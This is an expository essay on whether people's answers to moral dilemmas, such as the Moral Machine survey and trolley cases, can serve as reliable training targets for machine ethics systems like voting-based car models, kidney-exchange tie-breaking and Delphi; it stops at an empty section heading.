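# Whether Intuitions About Moral Dilemmas Can Serve as Reliable Training Data for Machine Ethics

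## The argument against training machines on dilemma judgements

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems whose decisions meet moral standards. Researchers need to specify what those standards require, and some do this by surveying the public about moral dilemmas, which are situations where every available option does serious harm or breaks a moral requirement. They then use the answers to determine what a machine should do.

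The best-known examples involve driverless cars. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe a typical question. Two women and a child are crossing the road, and an approaching car cannot stop in time. The respondent must choose whether the car stays on course and kills the child or swerves and kills the two women. The Moral Machine, an online survey that opened in 2016, has gathered almost 40 million decisions of this kind.

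Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare machine learning to dog training. A trainer cannot wire a dog's brain by hand, so they reward the right behaviour until the dog produces it on command. Similarly, a programmer gives a learning algorithm a training set of example inputs, with information about which outputs are desirable. The algorithm works out a procedure that produces those outputs and extends to new inputs. In the case of the women and the child, the input would be the scene and the desirable output would be whatever most respondents chose. If most of them would spare the child, the car learns to swerve in that scene and in similar ones that no respondent saw, without an engineer writing a rule that children come first. The model's target, meaning what it learns to reproduce, is people's recorded moral judgements.

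Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, cite work that extends such surveys beyond cars, using them to decide who should get scarce medical resources. Human judgements are also used to evaluate finished systems. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, findings from moral psychology provide a basis for comparing models' outputs with human decisions.

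Basl and Behrends object to the whole approach on engineering grounds. A designer has to decide how much of the training set to devote to crashes, and a car trained on rare crashes at the expense of ordinary driving may crash more often. Unlike the argument from unreliability, this objection would hold even if every survey answer were reliable.

### The trolley problem and moral intuition

Many of these questions descend from a puzzle in Philippa Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. She thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.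 The numbers are the same, but most of us are appalled at the idea of framing the man. Foot argued that the driver faces two duties of the same kind, not to injure the five and not to injure the one, and so should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one person in order to aid others, and our duty not to interfere with people is generally stricter than our duty to help them.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle and found a problem with that explanation. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander near a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and merely lets five people die, yet Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch and kill the one. A surgeon with five dying patients, however, may not cut up a healthy visitor for his organs. Both choose between killing one person and letting five die,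 so the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. Thomson used "the trolley problem" to mean the question of what does explain it. Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas because the choice is whether to harm some people to save others.

Foot and Thomson both worked from moral intuitions, which are moral judgements that come to mind without conscious reasoning. A considered judgement is one that a person makes with adequate information, time and impartiality, and keeps after reflection. It is hard to tell whether a survey answer records an intuition or a considered judgement. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a literature review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a model in which reasoning refines intuitions into judgements, but warns that some people sometimes take their intuitions at face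 value.

The time people have to answer a survey seems to affect their judgements. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked American adults whether a car should sacrifice one pedestrian or its one passenger. Of those told to answer within five seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given up to thirty seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded about a quarter of participants for answering too slowly or too quickly for their group, and people who take their time may differ from those who do not. Even the group with more time had at most half a minute to look at a cartoon of a crash, which does not amount to reflection.

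Critics say that our intuitions about runaway trolleys carry little weight because the cases are so far from the circumstances that shaped those intuitions. Philosophers' standard reply, as Paulo and colleagues report it, is that the evidence lies in the contrast between two similar cases, and that this contrast holds steady across large populations. Paulo and colleagues think the same defence could in principle cover the Moral Machine, perhaps after minor changes to its design, since it too presents cases in sequence. The defence looks weaker when applied to training. Comparing two cases removes a distortion only if it affects both equally, and a car in a crash has to act on the verdict for that crash, including any distortion in it.

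### The argument, premise by premise

Critics have put the case in various ways. Hubert Etienne, in a paper that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, opposes research of the Moral Machine type because he finds both its methods and its results unreliable. Boerstler and colleagues make a narrower complaint about surveys that put each question to each person only once. The common core is this:

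1. The target for a machine that makes moral decisions should depend only on what matters morally, or on what people stably value.
2. People's judgements about moral dilemmas also depend on other things.
3. A model that learns from those judgements learns that dependence too.
4. So those judgements are an unreliable target.

The "or" in the first premise covers two aims. A designer may want the car to do the right thing, or may only want it to act as the people around it would wish. Either way, the premise depends on a moral view about which factors are irrelevant. This is less of a difficulty than it sounds, because almost no moral theory gives weight to factors like a question's position on the page.

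Whether the second premise holds depends on how many people and cases it covers. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* sets out a similar argument whose conclusion is only that some people, in some cases, respond to factors they ought to ignore. The evidence is also uneven. After reviewing the experiments, the paper accepts that the order of questions affects judgements in marginal cases, but it finds no good evidence for the more famous claim that disgusting smells and clean hands do. A critic who relies on every alleged influence is therefore claiming too much.

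The third premise is that a machine learning model picks up whatever regularities its examples contain, wanted or not. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that has seen only red apples and might mistake a green one for a pear. Order effects in survey answers influence a model less directly. If the training set includes the scene and the answer but not the order of the questions, the model cannot learn that people answer differently after a harsher case. It learns a blend of the answers that depends on how many respondents happened to see the question under each condition.

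How much damage this does depends on the kind of error. Random error has no consistent direction, so it shrinks as answers accumulate. In an analogy that appears in the same review, the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg imagines litmus strips that show the right colour only 51% of the time. One strip is nearly worthless, but the majority colour among 10,000 independent strips would be right about 98% of the time. The calculation fails if all the strips come from a bad batch. Systematic error, which shifts answers in one direction, is like a bad batch. If a dilemma's description nudges people towards swerving, collecting more answers to the same description won't remove the bias.

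Note what the conclusion leaves open. It finds a fault in one target without showing that any other target has less of it.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

An answer is *repeatable* if the same person gives it again when nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who tells a health district one day to share resources equitably across its hospitals, and the next day to send them wherever they will treat the most patients. The district cannot know which policy the doctor prefers, if either. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, participants chose which of two patients should get a single kidney, and saw some of the same pairs again in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time.

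An answer is *invariant* if it stays the same when the question changes in morally irrelevant ways. In a 1993 experiment by Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen, half the participants read that throwing a switch would result in one person's death, and the other half read that it would result in five people being saved. The two groups' judgements differed even though the outcomes were identical.

An answer is *correct* if it is the right one. For those who doubt that moral questions have right answers, it is correct if the person would hold it on reflection. Suppose a woman choosing who gets a kidney passes over a patient because he has a criminal record. Later she thinks harder about what a transplant is for and decides that the record should not have counted, so her first answer was wrong by her own standards.

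She could easily have given that first answer ten times in a row. Boerstler and colleagues included past serious crimes among their patients' features, and a participant who held the same crimes against the same patient in every session would have scored perfectly for stability. That score measures how settled an attitude is, and prejudices can be very settled. Factual errors can be just as stable. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that wrong answer today and next week, however the question is worded.

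Testing whether people repeat their answers is still worthwhile, because if a question has one right answer, a person who has given both answers was wrong at least once. This doesn't apply to a dilemma whose options are balanced, or to one designed to have no right answer, as LaCroix thinks all dilemmas are. If people can't answer "neither" to such a dilemma, they have to pick a side, and picking the other side a week later isn't a mistake.

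Which meaning of "reliable" matters depends on the designer's goal. The answers must be correct if the car is meant to do the right thing, but repeatable and invariant if it is meant to represent the public. In the second case they arguably need to be reflective too, since people may not want a machine to enforce attitudes they would reject after an hour's thought.

### When the context ought to change the answer

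Verdicts can vary without violating invariance, because some changes to a case are morally relevant. Foot describes a doctor who is about to give one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each of whom could survive on a fifth of it. She thought we would say, with regret, that the one patient cannot have it all. If the doctor had promised him the drug, some people would change their answer and some would not, but few would call the promise irrelevant in the way that a question's place in a questionnaire is. Thomson's bystander also has to consider facts that may be hidden. The five on the track might be Mafia members who have tied the one workman down in the hope that someone will throw the switch. A respondent who gives a new verdict on learning this has judged well, and it would be a mistake to score the change as noise. Foot likewise thought it "not inconsistent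 of us" to treat the tram driver and the judge differently.

Two cases should get the same judgement if they match on every feature that a person would, on reflection, accept as morally relevant. This rule separates the two kinds of sensitivity, but one of Thomson's own examples shows that it can be hard to apply. In her example, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley here. Thomson dismisses the unease because she thinks an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference. But with the loop, the agent needs the man's body to save the five, as the surgeon needs the visitor's organs. Whether the unease is a bias or a perception of a moral difference depends on which description of the change one accepts, and philosophers disagree about that.

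Some machine-learning researchers now treat context as something to learn. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 300 scenarios around six actions that break a rule against killing, deceiving or breaking the law, and asked 101 people to blame the action, support it or stay neutral. Their system groups the contexts that shift people's verdicts. Its agreement with human judgements was about 60%, roughly double what a language model reached through prompting alone. This is evidence that much of the variation has a pattern, but not that the pattern is a good one, because biases have patterns too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists both the framing of outcomes and how closely the people involved are related among the features that move human verdicts. Many people would defend giving weight to kinship, but hardly anyone would defend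 giving weight to phrasing. A model that fits the answers well reproduces both effects, and an engineer can't use the quality of the fit to tell them apart.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the variation is small and confined to close cases, where either answer might be tolerable. Another is that the errors will cancel out when a model is trained on thousands of answers. Foot's work suggests a third, that some apparent inconsistency reflects moral reasons the experimenter failed to notice. Survey designers can argue that better questions, more time and an option to treat people equally would remove most of the problem. The most general reply is that rules from engineers, philosophers or legislators also rest on somebody's moral judgements, so giving up on surveys changes whose judgements count without solving the problem.

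## How answers to dilemmas become a target for a machine

The strength of these replies depends on how researchers use people's answers. Researchers who want a machine to act on survey answers usually follow six steps. They choose the features that describe a case, such as the ages of the people in danger, and generate cases by varying those features. They collect people's choices and fit a statistical model to them. Then they combine the respondents into a single model and apply it to cases that nobody has judged.

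Each step needs an assumption. The one that matters most for the argument about unreliability is in the fitting step, where researchers assume that each person has one fixed set of weights for the features and that their choices reveal it.

### Choosing the features

A model can only give weight to features on its list, so whoever writes the list assumes that it holds everything that matters morally.

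In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) let the public propose the features. They were studying kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty people named age as something to consider and ten as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three attributes and dropped the less popular ones, including dependants (18 and 5) and criminal record (9 and 4). They admit that their instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count,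 and that a low count may only mean that few people thought of the attribute.

The designers of the Moral Machine chose which features its dilemmas would vary. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes nine. Six are the potential victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues write that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others. However, if respondents favour executives over homeless people, a model fitted to their answers will too. The designers left out race and ethnicity, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that this omission is itself an ethical choice.

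### Generating the cases and collecting the choices

Each dilemma on the Moral Machine website has one to five characters on each side, drawn from 20 kinds that include a baby in a stroller, a criminal, a female doctor and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test the six factors about the victims, with two dilemmas for each factor, and the remaining one is entirely random. The other three factors vary at random throughout. Excluding the entirely random dilemmas, there are about 26 million possible cases. Respondents see a picture of each outcome, can open a written description, and click on the outcome they think the car should bring about. The website collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

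Researchers who use generated cases assume that a simplified scene can stand in for a real one. In the Moral Machine, the car identifies everybody and predicts who will die with complete certainty. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project tractable.

Each question is a pairwise comparison that asks which of two options the respondent prefers. It is also a forced choice, because respondents cannot abstain or treat both groups equally. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age must still click on one side, and the click counts as evidence of how much age matters to them. How much the missing option distorts the results is disputed. The respondents were also self-selected, since anyone who found the website could take part. Awad and colleagues think the sample may be close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public that would buy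 driverless cars first, and they warn policymakers not to treat it as representative.

Because there were 26 million cases, hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice. The largest existing collection of dilemma judgements therefore cannot directly show whether people would repeat their answers.

### What the Moral Machine found

Awad and colleagues report their main results as average marginal component effects, a measure that political scientists use to find out which features of a candidate win votes. For age, the effect is the probability that respondents spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older one, averaged over everything else that varied. Chance decided whether the young were passengers or pedestrians and whether the car had to swerve to spare them, so these differences balance out across millions of answers and leave the effect of age. Paulo and colleagues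 list all nine values:

| Respondents tended to spare | rather than | Average marginal component effect |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| People of higher status | People of lower status | 0.35 |
| The fit | The large | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
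| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Those the car spares by staying on course | Those it spares by swerving | 0.06 |

One group always had to die, so the two probabilities in each row add up to about one. A difference of 0.49 therefore means that respondents spared the younger group about three times in four. A difference of 0.06 means that they had only a very slight preference for keeping the car on course, which they chose about 53% of the time.

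An average like this does not show how the preference is spread among people. The 0.12 for women could arise if everyone slightly favoured women, or if about one person in eight always spared them and everyone else chose at random. An engineer might want to treat those two populations differently.

The values also depend on the mix of questions. The website had always set young against old and men against women. Later the researchers added a few dilemmas that set a group against a similar one, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. According to Awad and colleagues, including them with equal weight would roughly halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, and increase the effects of swerving, legality and being a passenger. The values would change even though nobody's moral views had, so 0.49 describes how people answered one particular set of questions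 and should not be read as the weight they attach to youth.

The calculation assumes little about how people decide, not even that they weigh features. But it does assume that a person would give the same answer to a dilemma wherever it came in the session and however the two options were arranged on the screen. The website randomly swapped the left and right positions, and the researchers say their design let them partly test these assumptions.

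### What the authors said the data were for

Awad and colleagues wanted to measure what the public expects of driverless cars. They argue that if people reject the rules that govern a crash, they will not buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads, and even rules that every ethicist agreed on would be useless. They give the example of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. The study's respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who refuse to favour children will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they do not conclude that the commission was wrong.

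This is a modest use of survey answers. A government can consider public opinion without obeying it, as it does with polls on taxation, and unreliable answers do limited damage if someone reads them critically before acting. More ambitiously, the article also calls the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and young lives possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, and describes a hoped-for future in which communities decide what is right and machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

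Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, who co-wrote the Moral Machine paper, also co-wrote a proposal to automate such decisions. LaCroix presents the proposal as a step taken a month after the Moral Machine results came out. But Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, say the conference version of their proposal was the first publication to use the Moral Machine data. They agree that the website began as a way to understand how people decide, and say their work started from the realisation that its data could also be used to automate decisions.

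### From choices to weights

An average marginal component effect describes past answers. A car needs a verdict on a scene that no respondent saw, and for that the researcher has to fit a model that predicts choices. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every option has a positive score, and the probability that option *i* beats option *j* is

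P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. If one score is three times the other, the stronger option wins 75% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every score changes nothing.

To cover new cases, researchers build the score out of features. They give each feature a weight, add up the weighted features to get a total for each option, and use the exponential of that total as the score. The formula then depends only on the lead that one option has over the other:

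P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−lead))

Suppose a respondent is choosing which of two patients gets a kidney, and her weights are 0.10 for each year of life the transplant would add and 0.5 for each child the patient has. Patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B but has one child fewer. The extra years give A a lead of 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, and having one child fewer reduces that lead to 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives about 0.62, so the model predicts that she would pick A about 62% of the time. If the patients had the same number of children, A would lead by 1.0 and she would pick A about 73% of the time.

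Fitting reverses this calculation. The researcher knows the choices but not the weights, so a computer searches for the weights that make those choices most probable.

The model assumes that the respondent's weights are fixed, so if she picks B, which it gives a 38% probability, her choice is attributed to chance. But she may have changed her mind since yesterday, or noticed something about B that is not on the list. The fixed weights also imply that a child is worth exactly five years of life to her, whether the patient is 30 or 70 and whether the child is a baby or an adult. The model will also produce weights for people who don't decide by weighing. Awad and colleagues point out that a Moral Machine user could follow a simple rule such as always letting the car go onward. A weighing model fitted to that person's answers will return a large weight for staying on course and accidental weights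 for everything else, without any indication that it is the wrong kind of model. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* describes other researchers' model of the Moral Machine data, which makes the same kind of assumption explicitly. It infers how much utility people assign to each characteristic of a victim, on the assumption that they decide as utilitarians do.

A model can predict choices well even if its weights don't describe how people make them, so using those weights is reasonable if prediction is the only aim. It is harder to defend when the weights are used to decide cases unlike those in the survey, because the only reason to trust the prediction there is that the weights represent something the person would stand by.

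### Combining people into one model

Noothigattu and colleagues took this approach furthest, using 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each side of a dilemma with 23 numbers, which recorded how many characters of each kind there were, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers, and whether they were crossing legally. They then estimated a weight for each number, separately for each person, using a model similar to Bradley–Terry in which the random part of a choice follows a bell curve.

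They then aggregated the voters' judgements, combining them into one model by averaging the 1.3 million sets of weights. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the averaged weights to compute a total for each option and chooses the highest. The car would have no time to hold a vote, and they proved that it doesn't need to. If the averaged model describes society's preferences, the option with the highest total is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally, and never ranks an option lower because it gained support. Most familiar voting rules meet those conditions. The proof settles which voting rule to use, but it assumes the model is accurate, so it doesn't show that the weights are right. Averaging also assumes that when voters hold conflicting views, a compromise between them is a sensible policy.

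Noothigattu and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2% on dilemmas with two options and 95.1% on dilemmas with ten. Accuracy here is how often the averaged model's choice matched the result of a simulated election among the individual models. High agreement means that averaging lost little information, but it doesn't measure how often the car would do the right thing, or even do what the voters wanted, because the individual models could be wrong about the voters. The researchers acknowledge that they had no way to check this on the real data.

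Voters in "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" answered about 14 questions each on average, and the model had to estimate 23 weights per voter. In a simulation with artificial voters and only ten features, the model picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. The paper concedes that 14 may be too few and cites later work by Kim and colleagues, who improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights. It also accepts that many users may have answered hastily or without much information, but expects averaging to cancel out much of this noise, which it will if the errors are random.

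LaCroix raises a more basic problem with scoring such a system. A researcher who judges a car's decisions by how closely they match the survey is using the survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* notes that they do not directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one.

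They also restrict the system to acting only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled what to do. Such moments may be very rare, which raises the question of why anyone should collect millions of answers about them. Azim Shariff, a co-author of the Moral Machine, answered it in an interview with Inside Science. He said that a car's exact position on the road will usually seem to raise no ethical issue, but that over millions or billions of such situations, either more cyclists or more passengers will die. He calls this the statistical trolley problem. His argument is a good reason to think that the trade-offs are real, but a weaker reason to take the weights from the Moral Machine, whose respondents chose between certain deaths. Someone who would have a car kill its passenger to save a cyclist has not said how much extra risk passengers should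 bear on every journey to make cyclists slightly safer.

### Kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues used their weights much more cautiously. They gave each of their three attributes two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each went through all 28 pairs and chose which patient should get a single kidney. They picked the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of his comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6.4%.

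The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each profile. The healthy young light drinker scored 1. The same patient scored 0.236 with a past cancer and 0.103 with a drinking habit instead. The lowest profile scored less than 0.003.

These scores measure how predictably people choose one patient over another. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the method for inviting people to read the scores as the value of saving each patient. They argue that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. If everybody would give the kidney to the patient with six months more to live, the gap between the two patients' scores would be enormous, even if everybody thought the difference between the patients was small.

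Freedman and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of transplants that the available donors make possible, then compares scores if several sets of swaps reach that number. For example, one patient might have blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so the scores decide which of the two type B patients gets a transplant. The algorithm never gives up a transplant to favour a higher-scoring patient. The researchers thought that would be inappropriate because they had not asked anybody to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another.

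How ties are broken affects who gets a kidney. In simulations covering five years of daily matching, the standard and the modified algorithm both found a kidney for about 62% of patients overall. The standard algorithm gave every profile roughly the same chance, but the modified one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed.

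The last result limits how much unreliable answers could matter here. An error in a score has little effect unless it reverses the order of two profiles. But the algorithm applies that order without exception. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up study, observes that the algorithm will always save the healthy young light drinker over the healthy young heavy drinker, although the fitted scores imply that about one respondent in eleven would choose the heavy drinker.

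The survey also described a somewhat different situation from the one the algorithm handles. Respondents read about a waiting list and imagined giving one kidney to one of two strangers, whereas patients in an exchange bring their own donors. Using the survey's weights in an exchange assumes that people would apply the same priorities in both situations, which the survey did not test.

### Delphi

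Delphi omits most of this procedure. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built it from a language model with about 11 billion parameters that already specialised in common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. A user types a short description and Delphi returns a short verdict. Its verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

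Delphi takes ordinary language as input, so nobody had to choose a list of features, and anything a user can put into words can affect the output. It does not model individuals, so it does not assume that each person has fixed weights. Training combines judgements from many crowdworkers into a single set of parameters. Unlike the voting-based system, Delphi has no number that an engineer can look up to see how much weight it gives to age.

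Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples it had not seen, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the strongest general language models. "Correct" again means agreement with the crowd. Jiang and colleagues openly describe Delphi as a model of the judgements people make. They credit a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls with the idea of working upwards from ordinary moral opinions, and add that Rawls later wanted principles of justice to correct those opinions where necessary. In their account, Delphi supplies only the part built up from ordinary opinions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Critics have questioned how far Delphi's verdicts amount to moral judgement.

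### How far these systems depend on dilemmas

The argument against dilemma judgements applies fully to the voting-based system, because all of its data are choices about whom a car should kill and it is meant to decide only sacrificial dilemmas. The kidney weights also come from dilemmas, since one patient always goes without, but the algorithm uses them only to choose among plans that already achieve the maximum number of transplants. Delphi depends on dilemmas least. Its training examples are mostly situations like helping a friend spread fake news, which involve no terrible choice and on which most people would agree. To show that Delphi's target is unreliable, a critic needs evidence about everyday judgements, not just trolley problems.

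The same method can also work on ordinary decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an application with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work well. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This setting is more favourable than the Moral Machine's because there are few voters, each answers many questions, and the questions are familiar and don't involve choosing who dies.

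None of these papers reports a carmaker or a transplant service using such a model. Noothigattu and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept. Freedman and colleagues say the same of theirs, and advise against using their weights on real patients until doctors, patients and policymakers have helped to set them. According to the follow-up study, a committee was still setting priorities for the US national kidney exchange in 2020, in an opaque and ad hoc way. These accounts are too old to show what companies or hospitals have adopted by 2026. Delphi was opened to the public as an online demonstration, which received over four million queries. Other researchers have used it as a component in experimental systems, for example to steer software agents in text-based games towards social norms.

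## How the design of a dilemma changes the answer

Anyone who collects people's answers to train a model must first decide which answers to offer, what task to set and how closely the scene should resemble a real decision. In experiments, the available answers and the task have made a large difference to how people respond. They would have made little difference if people had settled views about whom a car should spare. Whether people read about a crash or saw one through a headset has mattered much less.

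### Offering equal treatment as an answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick a side in every dilemma. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this format explained why visitors seemed to favour women, the young and people of high status. They recruited roughly representative samples in Britain and the United States, and kept the 2,352 people who passed attention checks. They asked about one feature at a time instead of showing crash scenes. About half the participants had to say whether a self-driving car should, for example, kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

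Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved the women. Among those who had the third option, 97.9% took it. Paulo and colleagues give the figures for age and for numbers from the study's supplement:

| Question | Answer when forced to choose | Chose equal treatment, study 1 | Chose equal treatment, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or the elderly | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
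| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Bigman and Gray ran the second study because "treat equally" was the only answer in the first that did not mention killing, so people might have liked it for that reason alone. In the second study, 843 Americans saw a reworded option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Equal treatment lost some support but was still the majority answer for gender, age, fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

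In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars they would allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car had to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on people's age, gender and status, and 89.9% of participants rejected it. This was also a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together, so someone who wanted cars to favour children but not the rich could not express that preference.

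Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The Moral Machine's totals might then have revealed a racial bias, but Bigman and Gray think this would not mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. They think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and class.

Even with an equality option, an engineer still has to decide how to use the answers. In the group forced to choose, 96.1% saved children and 3.9% saved the elderly, so a Bradley–Terry model would give children a score about 25 times as high. In the group offered the equality option, 22.2% saved children, 0.5% saved the elderly and the rest chose equality. If the engineer discards the equality answers as ties, children score about 44 times as high, and the preference looks stronger than it did when people had no way to decline. This ratio is rough because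 the 0.5% is only about six people. If the engineer counts each tie as half a vote for each side, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agree that the method of measurement can affect the results but dispute how much the equality answers reveal. They point out that one could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and they expect fewer people would choose it under that description. Even the milder rewording in the second study cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may be due to differences between the participants, because the first study used representative samples from two countries and the second used an American online panel.

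They also argue that Moral Machine users could have ignored age. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so a user who thought age irrelevant could have decided based on the other features. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

This is a good argument against the idea that forced choice creates preferences people didn't have, since indifferent respondents would have split evenly. But a person can have a preference and still not want a machine to act on it. Someone who believes a car should ignore age may still click to spare the child, and her click would be recorded the same way as that of someone who wants cars to put children first.

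Asking about each feature separately may also have exaggerated people's preferences. In the Moral Machine's crash scenes, users spared women about 56% of the time, but 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's forced group chose to spare women when they considered gender alone. Other features in a detailed scene will often outweigh a slight preference for women, but that preference decides the answer when gender is the only difference. Awad and colleagues see it as an advantage of their own method that it measures how much each priority weighs against others.

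Their main evidence is an unpublished part of the original experiment. After the 13 dilemmas, users who volunteered to help explain their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user who thought age should not count could put it in the middle. No text described the midpoint, so no loaded wording could attract or repel users. More than 99% of the users who saw the page moved at least one slider, which produced 585,531 sets of answers.

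The slider responses confirmed the strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For four features with weak effects in the main experiment (swerving, fitness, gender and whether the victims were pedestrians), the most common position was the midpoint. The slider responses clearly conflicted with the dilemma choices only on social status. Users had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues think the dilemma choices reflected an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

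In the main results, status and lawfulness had effects of the same size, 0.35. Users endorsed their preference for the lawful but rejected their preference for the rich, and a model trained only on their answers to the dilemmas cannot tell which preference they endorsed.

Paulo and colleagues doubt that the sliders are a fair test of the strong preferences. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, and people may not like to contradict what they have just said. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at the sliders that users had moved. This only partly answers the objection, because a user whose age slider starts close to the baby can drag it halfway to the middle and still appear to favour the young. Paulo and colleagues note that many users moved their sliders for age and numbers towards the middle.

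The difference over age remains unexplained. Most slider users favoured the young, whereas most people in both of Bigman and Gray's studies chose equality when they could. Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or that people's preferences may be "fragmented, inconsistent" and "yet to be solidified". If the second explanation is right, there is no true weight for age that a better survey could find.

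### What people might mean by equality

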